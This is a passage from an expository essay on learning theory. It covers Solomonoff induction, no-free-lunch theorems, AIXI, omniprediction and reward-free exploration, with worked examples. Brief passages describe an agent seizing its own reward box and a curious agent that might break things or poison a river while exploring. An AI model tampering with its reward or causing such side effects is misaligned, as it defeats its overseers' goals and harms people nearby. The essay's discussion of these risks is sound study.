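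This advice has the form "if you want this, do that". The claim about how many times each rule can change its guess is a theorem, and it holds even for people who don't mind changing their minds. Other inquirers might care more about speed or making few errors along the way. Philosophers also disagree about whether reaching the truth is the right test. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, defines convergentism as the view that we should assess methods by their ability to reach the truth across a range of possible scenarios, and compares it with rivals such as explanationism, which focuses on the explanatory merits of theories.

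Once somebody has chosen a question and decided what each hypothesis means, whether a hypothesis is true doesn't depend on what anybody wants. The tenant and the landlord disagree about whether the thermostat has got better, but they could agree about whether the furnace needs 11 minutes to warm the room by one degree. Knowing this would help either of them, whatever temperature they wanted. Truth is still like other ends in some ways, since people can want it or be indifferent to it, and few of them want the truth about the shape of the 20,000th leaf.

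This independence from preferences holds only for exact truth. Suppose one of the woman's hypotheses misses a real culprit and another wrongly blames a harmless food, and each mistake makes her wrong about one meal a month. The two hypotheses have the same PAC error, but she would be much safer with the second. Someone mainly worried about giving up a favourite food might prefer the first. Which hypothesis is closer to the truth therefore depends on how much each mistake matters.

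Gold's criterion therefore leaves less room for preferences than the PAC criterion does. But his theorem shows that learners sometimes cannot reach the exact truth, even with quite simple classes of hypotheses. A theorist who wants a standard learners can meet will often have to decide which errors to tolerate, and that decision usually depends on how the answer will be used.

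## Can a single learner be general-purpose?

The woman with the rash considered only ten foods, so her diary could never have led her to blame the washing powder. A general-purpose learner needs a class of hypotheses that covers any problem it might meet, and a way to divide its confidence among them before it has any data. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using the class of all computer programs.

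### Every program at once

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Suppose a householder writes down 1 for each week the rubbish lorry comes and 0 for each week it doesn't. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a hypothesis about this record. It gives an $n$-bit program a weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and it discards any program whose output contradicts the record so far. To predict next week, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0.

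Suppose a language has only three programs. A 2-bit program prints 0 forever, a 3-bit program alternates between 0 and 1, and a 5-bit program alternates for four weeks and then prints 1 forever. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Only the two longer programs match the record 0, 1, 0, 1. The 3-bit program has four times the weight of the 5-bit program, so the learner gives a probability of 0.8 to no lorry coming in the fifth week.

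If the lorry does alternate, a learner that always bets on the likelier symbol will lose at most three bets, however many years the householder keeps the record. This is because each lost bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, and the total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the 1/8 that belongs to the true program.

A real language has infinitely many programs, and some sources of data involve chance. The full theory therefore feeds random coin flips into a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program, and asks how likely its output is to begin with the record $x$:

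$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},\qquad P(\text{next is }1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

Here $p$ ranges over the shortest inputs that make the machine print $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. As Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), one can also write such predictors as Bayesian mixtures. A standard choice is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

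where $\nu$ ranges over the possible sources of the data, $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the source produces $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the source's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are the learner's prior.

If the true source is $\mu$, then $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, because $\mu$ contributes one of the terms and none of the others is negative. Now score each forecast by its log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of one half costs one bit, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that Solomonoff's predictor never loses more than $K(\mu)$ bits in total compared with somebody who knew the true source from the beginning. A standard inequality between log loss and squared error then gives

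$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the predicted and true probabilities that symbol $t$ is a 1. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to no more than 35 over an endless future, so they must shrink towards zero. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind 14 years after his original proposal, and it is the key result that justifies using his method on long sequences from simple sources.

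These formulas don't rank one outcome above another. The forecasts are the same whether the householder wants the lorry to come or dreads the noise. Log loss and squared error appear only as success criteria in theorems about the predictor, and the forecasts don't depend on those theorems. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of Marcus Hutter's work on this subject, says that the problem of an unknown environment is "solved" for tasks like sequence prediction and classification.

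### Every learner is right half the time

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, seem to show that no single learner can be general-purpose. According to one of them, all learners do equally well on unseen cases if we average over all possible problems.

The smallest interesting example has three bowls of porridge, one hot, one warm and one cold, each either tasty (T) or not (N). A learner tastes the hot and warm bowls and guesses whether the cold one is tasty. The table compares a learner that guesses "the same as the warm bowl" with one that guesses the opposite.

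| Hot | Warm | Cold (unseen) | "Same as warm" | "Opposite of warm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | right | wrong |
| T | T | N | wrong | right |
| T | N | T | wrong | right |
| T | N | N | right | wrong |
| N | T | T | right | wrong |
| N | T | N | wrong | right |
| N | N | T | wrong | right |
| N | N | N | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight labellings, as any other learner would be. Whatever the first two bowls taste like, the two remaining labellings differ only in the cold bowl, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a similar example with breakfast on three successive mornings. There are 128 possible rules for predicting each morning's breakfast from the earlier ones. Across the eight possible histories, every rule makes no errors in one, one error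 in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By this reasoning, choosing the method that did best on held-back data is no more sensible than choosing the one that did worst. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the average depends on treating all eight labellings as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, the bowls already tasted carry no information about the cold one. But one cook's porridge might tend to be all good or all bad. If TTT and NNN each have probability 1/4 and the other six labellings each have 1/12, "same as warm" is right two-thirds of the time.

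Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker lesson, that any fixed rule for getting from data to conclusions must favour some possibilities over others. They reply that many standard methods are not fixed rules, because these methods take a class of hypotheses as input along with the data. The woman's method was to pick any set of culprits that fits her diary. The PAC bound covers this method for *any* finite class that contains the truth, whereas picking the set that fits worst has no such guarantee. One method can therefore be better than another without assuming that the world is easy to learn about. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly finds that learning methods can be justified relative to a class of hypotheses, but that no class has an absolute justification.

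This is a good defence of learning theory, but it doesn't produce a general-purpose learner, since somebody still has to supply the class. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single broad assumption, that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, is enough for the problems people actually meet. If every string of bits is equally likely, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so Wolpert's average consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to find. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of many real datasets, which would have been practically impossible if the labels had been random. They also rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on adverts into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still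 learned well enough for the researchers to prove bounds on their errors for new data.

These experiments are strong evidence that real problems share some structure, though people also tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. The experiments can't show that the structure will continue, because inferring this from past datasets already relies on induction. Solomonoff's predictor makes a similar assumption through its weights. If that assumption fails in the way Wolpert's average supposes, and the data are like a series of fair coin flips, the predictor's forecasts converge to one half, which is the best possible forecast.

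### A learner that nobody can build

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable because it must determine what every program prints in order to discard the ones that contradict the record. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general method can identify them all in advance.

In 1963, Hilary Putnam showed that a cleverer design can't fix this. Suppose the householder has a computable predictor, and the lorry driver has a copy of it. Each week the driver runs the program on the record so far and does whichever thing it gives the lower probability, or either if the odds are even. The predictor will never give more than a 50% chance to what happens, however long the record becomes. Yet the driver follows a simple mechanical rule, which another program could predict perfectly. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor avoids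 this problem only because no driver could calculate its forecasts.

Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction, which is right if a method must be something a person or machine could carry out. But an uncomputable function can still serve as a definition, and we can use Solomonoff's to describe learning about every computable source without giving the learner a goal.

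Many researchers treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal to approximate, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. Sterkenburg objects that this gives very little guidance, because any computable learner counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits. Even a close approximation may predict badly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) constructs approximations that differ from the ideal only after an opening sequence to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability. If that probability is one in a million and the next 1,000 forecasts are altered, the average loss under the ideal predictor's own probabilities is at most 0.001. But in a world that always produces that opening, each altered forecast adds one half to the squared error, for a total of 500.

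The forecasts also depend on the programming language. Suppose another language needs 5 bits for the alternating program and 3 bits for the one that switches to a weekly lorry. After the same four weeks, the probability of a week without a lorry falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Two universal languages can simulate each other, so switching between them changes any source's complexity by at most the length of a translation program, which is the same for all sources. This limits the number of extra errors, but the limit can be arbitrarily large. If the translation program takes a million bits, the bound is useless to a householder who will see only a few thousand collections.

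Sterkenburg adds that the learner is guaranteed to succeed eventually under any prior that gives every source in the class some positive weight, whether or not the prior favours simple sources. The weights affect only how soon the learner succeeds. Choosing the weights, and so the language, is therefore an assumption about which patterns are likely, not a preference about how the world should be.

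### Adding a reward

Around 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to a learner that acts, called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that respond to actions, and it weights them by complexity as before. It then follows the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that makes this sum as large as possible:

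$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

$V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\nu$, usually with later rewards counting for less. The weights come from Solomonoff, and the goal enters only through $V$. Replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ in this calculation would make AIXI seek the lowest reward without changing its prior or how it updates its beliefs.

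In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use $\Upsilon(\pi)$ to measure intelligence, which they informally define as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. The weights in $\Upsilon(\pi)$ express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

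Legg and Hutter say that their definition of intelligence requires a goal. They allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without an objective, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This may be true of an agent that never uses what it knows, but it isn't true of Solomonoff's predictor, which has no goal yet produces forecasts that anybody can read, check and use.

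One of their examples shows that their measure is far from a measure of learning. In a very complex environment that always gives the highest reward, every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. An agent that worked out the environment's whole structure would score no better there than one that had learned nothing.

The reward also changes how the prior affects learning. The householder's predictor sees whether the lorry comes, whatever it forecast, so a bad prior can delay learning but can't prevent it. But an agent's beliefs influence its actions, which influence what it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this dependence to build a "dogmatic" prior. They pick any computable routine and add a hypothesis that the world is normal while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates.

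Suppose this hypothesis starts with ten times as much weight as the ordinary mixture of environments. On a scale where perfect reward forever is worth 1, the agent can expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from a departure, even if the ordinary mixture predicts perfect reward. So it will keep to the routine as long as the routine's expected reward is above 0.1. The agent is like a diner who believes that every restaurant but one will poison them. Both hypotheses predict safe meals at the usual place, so eating there never gives the diner evidence against the belief.

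Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI sticks to a routine that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. If it cared only about the next reward, no threat about the future could stop it from predicting well. Leike and Hutter also prove that some versions of AIXI score close to the lowest possible intelligence when a different universal machine supplies the weights for the score, and that with a suitable machine, doing nothing scores close to the highest. So AIXI has no guarantee comparable to the one in prediction, which limits how much the choice of language matters.

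Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it may never learn what other actions would lead to. Giving it an incentive to explore helps, as does making it seek knowledge instead of reward. But they warn that a learner that explores enough to be sure of finding the best policy may have to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

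*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) has since removed the reward signal from Hutter's theory. The agent instead maximises the expected value of a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. The paper proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to its value. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets utility $1-1/n$ for first pressing a button at step $n$, and 0 for never pressing it. Every policy that presses the button can be improved by waiting one more step, but an agent that always waits gets 0.

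This generalisation shows that the same universal learner can serve a very wide range of goals. It also makes explicit a choice that was implicit in the original theory, which is what utility to assign to histories that end. The agent needs such a utility because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing observations. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the first reward is weighted by 1/2 and each later reward by half the previous weight, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

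That calculation treats the end as something like death, with no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions and anything could happen next. They show that a cautious rule for ignorance, which counts only the reward the agent can be sure of, gives the same values as the standard theory. For more general utility functions, the two readings can give different values, so a theorist has to decide what the gaps in the agent's beliefs mean before saying what it should do.

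### A learner with no model of itself

AIXI treats its environment as a separate machine that takes in actions and sends back observations. Its hypotheses are programs for that machine, and since AIXI is uncomputable, none of them can describe AIXI's own calculations. Solomonoff's predictor can't represent itself either. The most general learners in this theory therefore have no model of themselves, which is good evidence that general learning doesn't require self-awareness. But these learners are ideals with unlimited computing power, and a real learner might need some knowledge of itself to decide which calculations are worth doing.

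A learner can adapt to its own effects without recognising them. If a thermostat's electronics warm its sensor by a constant half-degree, the thermostat can still learn to predict the readings, because this warmth is as easy to learn as warmth from a nearby wall. Learning is harder when the effect depends on the learner's own reasoning, as with Putnam's lorry driver. Solomonoff's error bound holds only if the true source is among the hypotheses. A world that contains the predictor and reacts to its forecasts is generally not among them, so the bound does not apply.

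The problem is worse for a learner that also acts. Suppose a robot runs AIXI and has a dial on its back that controls how many steps ahead it plans. When AIXI considers turning the dial, its formula assumes that it will go on choosing the best actions afterwards, because the formula doesn't allow for a change in how AIXI chooses. AIXI could learn that its commands stop having their usual effects once the dial has moved, but it can't represent the reason, which is that the dial changes the calculation itself.

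The reward also has to come from within the same world. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, acknowledge that a universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents, and that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment. They say that the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret that state, but they leave it inside the environment for convenience. They also note that if the agent controlled the reward completely, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time. A robot may have that control if its goal system is a box it can reach and open.

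The reward box problem arises only because the agent pursues reward, but the lorry driver defeats a computable predictor that has no goal. Removing the goal therefore doesn't solve the problem of a learner that is part of the world it is learning about. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power, takes a different approach to this problem.

### Bodies instead of programming languages

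The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks it is a mistake to begin with a program separate from the world. How simple a program is depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about AIXI's intelligence depends partly on an interpreter that nobody has specified. Bennett begins instead with an embodied system, whose physical make-up determines which situations it can distinguish and what it can do in them. A task consists of some situations and the outputs that count as correct in them, and learning means using a few examples to find a rule that also works for the rest of the task.

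Bennett proposes choosing the weakest rule that fits the examples instead of the shortest. A rule is weaker if it is compatible with more possible cases, so the weakest rule that fits is no more specific than the examples require. Suppose a robot has opened two doors by pushing them. "Push these two doors" and "push any door" both fit, but the second rule is weaker because it covers many more cases. The first rule could be shorter in a programming language that has a very short name for those two doors, but that wouldn't make it more useful.

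Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no other way of choosing a rule does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on some. This is because a weaker rule is correct for more of the possible tasks. The result doesn't contradict Wolpert, who averaged over labellings rather than over tasks in Bennett's sense. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest rules also worked for new cases more often than the shortest ones.

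This is a serious answer to Leike and Hutter, because we can examine a robot's body, whereas the choice of a universal machine seems arbitrary. But the assumption that all tasks are equally likely largely takes the place of Solomonoff's weighting by program length, and it needs its own defence. If most real doors open with a handle, "push any door" is a poor rule however weak it is. How the world is divided into situations also matters, because it determines how many cases a rule covers.

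Bennett's theory also relies on a standard, because a task includes the outputs that count as correct. Staying alive might supply that standard for a living thing, and a designer might supply it for a robot. Solomonoff's theory needs no such standard, but it has to assume a programming language and describes a learner that stands outside the world. Bennett's theory places the learner in the world, but defines what it has learned only relative to what it was supposed to do.

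## Can a system learn usefully before it knows its goal?

Somebody has to tell Bennett's learner which outputs count as correct before it can learn anything. People and animals often learn things before they have a use for them. Scott's visitor noticed the library before anyone asked the way there, and Tolman's rats learned the layout of a maze before it contained any food. How well this works depends on whether the learner chooses its own data. A learner that only watches sees the same things however people later use its knowledge, so its case is simpler than that of a learner that has to choose what to observe.

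### One forecast for every decision

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of frost each evening. A fruit grower can heat the orchard for 100 euros a night, and loses 1,000 euros of blossom if frost comes while the heaters are off. The town can grit its roads for 400 euros, and frost on ungritted roads costs it 1,000. If the true probability is 20%, doing nothing costs each of them 200 euros on average, so the grower should heat and the town should not grit. The grower should act when the probability is above 10%, and the town when it is above 40%. Both can use the same forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know about either of them.

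To train a forecaster to report that number, we need a loss that rewards honesty. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, give the standard definition. A loss is *proper* if, whatever the true probability $p$, reporting $p$ gives an expected loss at least as low as reporting anything else. Statisticians also call such a loss a proper scoring rule. Squared error is proper. If the forecaster reports $q$, the expected squared error is

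$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. Absolute error isn't proper, because its expected value is $p+(1-2p)q$. With a true probability of 20%, this equals $0.2+0.6q$, so the forecaster does best by announcing that frost is impossible, and the grower loses the blossom.

Each decision maker's goals produce a proper loss, even though such losses may look free of anybody's goals. We can charge the forecaster whatever the grower loses by trusting the forecast, which is 100 euros for any forecast above 10%, and 1,000 euros for a lower forecast followed by frost. No report then has a lower expected charge than the true probability. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, note that designing the best predictor for a single decision maker amounts to minimising such a proper loss.

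The true probabilities minimise every proper loss in expectation, but different proper losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the true probability is 20%, one forecaster says 5% and another says 50%. The first has the lower expected squared error, by 0.0675. But if the grower trusts the first forecaster, he leaves the heaters off and loses 200 euros on average, compared with 100 if he trusts the second. The town does better with the first forecaster, at a cost of 200 euros instead of 400. So training on squared error serves some users better than others unless the forecaster learns the exact probabilities, which real forecasters rarely do.

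*U-Calibration* (2023) proves a general version of this. Calibrated forecasts can guarantee low regret for every possible user, but forecasts optimised for one scoring rule, such as squared error, can't. A user's regret is how much more they lost than they would have lost by repeating the single best action every day. A forecaster is calibrated if frost comes on about 20% of the nights with a 20% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast.

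The same paper finds that calibration isn't strictly necessary, whereas *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that calibration is equivalent to no decision maker with bounded utility having regret. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of regret. The earlier paper compares the grower's record with doing the same thing every night. The later one uses a harder test, grouping the nights by forecast and checking whether the grower could have done better on, for example, all the nights with a 20% forecast.

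### Competing with the best rule for every loss

Calibrated forecasts can still be very uninformative. Suppose half of all nights are clear, with a 40% chance of frost, and the rest are cloudy, with none. A forecaster who says 20% every night is perfectly calibrated. The grower who trusts these forecasts heats every night, for 100 euros a night. By looking at the sky and heating only on clear nights, the grower would have spent 50 euros a night on average. No way of using the constant forecast can match that, because it is the same on clear and cloudy nights.

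Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, introduced a stronger standard. Let $x$ be what the forecaster observes that evening, $y$ be 1 if frost comes and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathcal C$ be a class of rules that choose an action directly from $x$. A predictor $f$ is an *omnipredictor* for a family of losses if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family, there is a function $k_\ell$ such that

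$$\mathbb E[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E[\ell(y,c(x))]+\delta.$$

The post-processing function $k_\ell$ turns a forecast into an action without using any more data, just as the grower turns every forecast above 10% into "heat". The definition requires that one predictor, combined with a different $k_\ell$ for each user, does almost as well as the best rule in $\mathcal C$ for that user.

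A condition called *multicalibration*, which researchers developed to stop predictors from treating some groups of people unfairly, makes this possible. Divide the nights into groups that get the same forecast, and make each group's forecast equal to how often frost actually comes in it. The groups are multicalibrated if, within each group $i$, every rule $c$ in the class satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb E_i[c(x)\,y]-\mathbb E_i[c(x)]\,\mathbb E_i[y]\big|\le\alpha$$

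for some small $\alpha$. The left-hand side is the size of the covariance between the rule and the frost. It measures whether the rule still contains information about frost that the forecast has missed. For the constant forecast and the rule "heat on clear nights", it is $0.2-0.5\times0.2=0.1$. If the forecaster says 40% on clear nights and 0% on cloudy ones, the rule never varies within a group, so the covariance is zero.

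Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration, even if it holds only on average over the groups, gives an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. (A loss is convex if the loss from a compromise between two actions is at most the average of their losses.) The error $\delta$ is at most $2\alpha B$, where $B$ is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the action, plus a small term that some losses need. If the grower's action is the fraction of the orchard to heat, $B$ is 900 euros. With $\alpha=0.001$, the grower pays at most 1.80 euros a night more than with the best rule in the class.

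The proof considers one group at a time. A rule may choose different actions on different nights in the group. If the loss is convex, replacing the rule's actions on frosty nights with their average, and doing the same for frost-free nights, does not increase the total loss. But since the covariance is small, the two averages are almost the same, so the rule does hardly any better than one fixed action for the whole group. The best fixed action is the one the grower would choose from the group's frost frequency.

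Gopalan and colleagues show that the result can fail without convexity. The argument also becomes more complicated when the outcome is a quantity. Suppose a harvest yields nothing with probability 0.4, and otherwise yields between 80 and 100 sacks, with every amount equally likely. The best single prediction is 54 sacks under squared error and about 83 under absolute error. Gopalan and colleagues use a similar case to show that knowing one of these predictions isn't enough to work out the other. A learner that doesn't yet know the loss must therefore predict a whole probability distribution.

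For yes-or-no outcomes, a system needs very few extra examples to learn without knowing the loss. An earlier method needed a number of examples that grew as $\varepsilon^{-10}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a single known loss. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ignoring constants, that is ten billion examples instead of a hundred. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the number to essentially that needed to minimise one loss, by using a weaker condition than full calibration. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so using it to reach omniprediction took more examples than necessary. The methods that used the fewest examples tended to produce randomised predictors, which can give different forecasts for two identical nights. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration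 and Omniprediction*, have since shown that this randomness isn't needed.

Learning without knowing the loss may take many more examples when there are more possible outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method for $k$ outcomes that needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-(k+1)}$ examples. With ten outcomes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is a hundred billion, though a better method might exist.

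An omnipredictor still isn't useful for every purpose, because it is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best rule in $\mathcal C$. If none of those rules uses information about clouds, the constant forecast of 20% could meet that standard. Training the learner doesn't require knowing what its users want, but somebody must decide which patterns are worth looking for.

### Exploring without a reward

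A forecaster finds out whether frost came no matter what anyone did about it. But a robot in an unfamiliar building sees only the rooms it enters, so it has to decide where to go before it knows what it will be looking for.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide this problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the robot moves around for a number of episodes, each $H$ steps long with a fresh start, and records what happens without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, the robot is given a reward function, which may be deliberately difficult, and must use only its records to produce a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The same records must work for any number of reward functions.

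Their method uses temporary rewards to train the robot to reach each room at each step, giving 1 for being in that room at that step and 0 otherwise. The robot then follows randomly chosen policies from those it has learned, and the method counts the outcomes to estimate how likely each move is to lead to each room. It can safely neglect any rooms that are almost impossible to reach, because they can't add much to any policy's expected reward.

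Let $S$ be the number of states, such as rooms, and $A$ the number of actions available in each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues' method needs

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^7S^4A}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes. They also prove that any method needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which is $S$ times as many as when the robot knows the reward from the beginning. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, raised this lower bound to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for environments where the effects of actions may change from step to step. That matches the best existing method. The corresponding bound for a known reward is $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$.

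For example, take a building with 10 rooms, 4 possible moves from each and 10 steps per episode. Each step can earn at most 1 point, and the policy must be within 0.2 points of the best. The bounds come to about one million episodes with a known reward and ten million without. These numbers leave out constants and describe the worst case, so they are useful for comparison but don't predict how many episodes a real robot would need. The smaller-looking second term of Jin and colleagues' formula also matters, since in this building it comes to two trillion episodes, against one billion for the first. Ridel and Cohen's method has a much smaller second term, and its two terms together come to 30 million episodes.

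The extra factor of $S$ arises because the robot has to learn more about each move when it doesn't know the reward. If it knows the reward, it needs only one number for each move from a given room, the average reward that follows. If it doesn't, somebody might later put the prize in any combination of rooms, so the robot needs the probability of ending up in each room. With 10 rooms and 4 moves, that is 400 probabilities for each step instead of 40 averages.

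Ridel and Cohen's comparison also shows that the full factor of $S$ comes from preparing for *every* reward. The robot can be uncertain about which reward it will get without incurring that factor: if the reward comes from a fairly small list that the robot has in advance, $S$ disappears from the main term. Preparing for every reward is a lot of extra work for a robot that will only ever fetch parcels or water plants, but it could be well worth it for one whose owner keeps inventing new jobs.

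### Is curiosity a goal?

Jin and colleagues' robot explores by pursuing temporary rewards, which raises the question of whether a learner needs an objective to explore. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaced the reward in Hutter's AIXI with a preference for information. The agent seeks observations that are improbable under its prior, because these rule out the most hypotheses. This works in environments without chance, but the agent could watch coin flips forever, since every long sequence of flips is improbable.

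Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent chooses actions for how much they should change its beliefs. If $w(\nu)$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ before an observation and $w'(\nu)$ its weight afterwards, the information gained is

$$\sum_\nu w'(\nu)\log_2\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose the agent can flip a coin it knows is fair, or one that it thinks is equally likely to land heads 2/3 or 1/3 of the time. Flipping the fair coin can't change any of the agent's weights, so the agent gains nothing. One flip of the other coin moves the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The agent will therefore flip the second coin, but will have less reason to keep flipping it as it becomes sure of the bias.

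This agent has a goal in the ordinary sense, because it ranks possible futures and acts to bring about the ones it prefers. That goal can conflict with people's goals, since the agent might break a vase to learn how the pieces scatter. But no one has to supply a reward from outside, because the agent can calculate the information gain from its own beliefs. To do this, it must represent those beliefs and work out how they would change. This takes more self-knowledge than Solomonoff's predictor has, but it hardly amounts to self-awareness.

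A learner can also explore without any goal by moving at random, but this can be extremely slow. Suppose a room lies at the end of a corridor that requires ten correct moves in a row, with four choices each time and a return to the start after any mistake. A random explorer will need about a million attempts, on average, to reach the room. So learning by acting doesn't require an objective, but an objective can make it vastly faster.

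A drawback of curiosity about everything is that the agent values all information equally, so it would study even Doyle's 20,000th leaf. Jin and colleagues' method collects only information that could matter for some reward.

### When exploring does harm that nobody can undo

A stranded hiker will starve without eating either the red berries or the black ones. One kind is safe and the other is deadly, but the hiker doesn't know which. However the hiker chooses, the choice will be fatal at least half the time in one of the two possible worlds. No learning method can guarantee to do nearly as well in both worlds as somebody who knew the answer, because a wrong choice kills the hiker before they can learn from it. Learning theorists call such a mistake a *trap*.

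The guarantees for reward-free exploration avoid this problem by assuming that every episode starts afresh. Real explorers have to use what they already know instead. The hiker could rub a berry on the skin first, ask someone who grew up nearby, or watch what the birds eat (though birds eat some berries that poison people). Each helps only if the hiker already knows something about poisons, people or birds.

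Not knowing the goal makes traps harder to recognise. Breaking an egg is irreversible, and whether it is a mistake depends on whether anyone wants the egg whole. A learner that might later receive any reward function would have to treat every irreversible change as a possible trap, because one of those functions rewards keeping things as they were. But some facts, such as whether an egg has two yolks, may be very hard to discover without breaking something. So a learner that must be ready for every goal sometimes can't both explore fully and keep all its options open. Knowing even a little about the goal, such as that it will involve omelettes, helps with this problem.

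Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter report that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because an agent stuck in one has nothing more to learn. This protects the agent only from traps it can foresee, and it does not protect anyone else. For example, the agent has no reason to avoid an experiment that would poison a river, unless the poisoning would limit what the agent could learn afterwards.

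### Acting on a new reward at once

After reward-free exploration, the robot must still work out a new policy each time somebody gives it a reward function. This is easy with ten rooms but can take a lot of computation for a body with dozens of joints. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) do most of that computation before the reward function is given.

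Their method starts from visits. If the robot is in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows some policy, let $M(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of later visits to state $s'$, with more distant visits counting for less. The value of the action is then the sum of $M(s,a,s')\,r(s')$ over all states, where $r$ is the reward. The visits don't depend on the reward once we have fixed the policy, but the best policy does depend on the reward. The method therefore learns a whole family of policies $\pi_z$, each labelled by a list of numbers $z$, and approximates their visits by

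$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

$F$ is the *forward* representation, which describes where an action leads, and $B$ is the *backward* representation, which describes states as destinations. $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ appears in the training data. When a reward arrives, the robot calculates

$$z=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s'),$$

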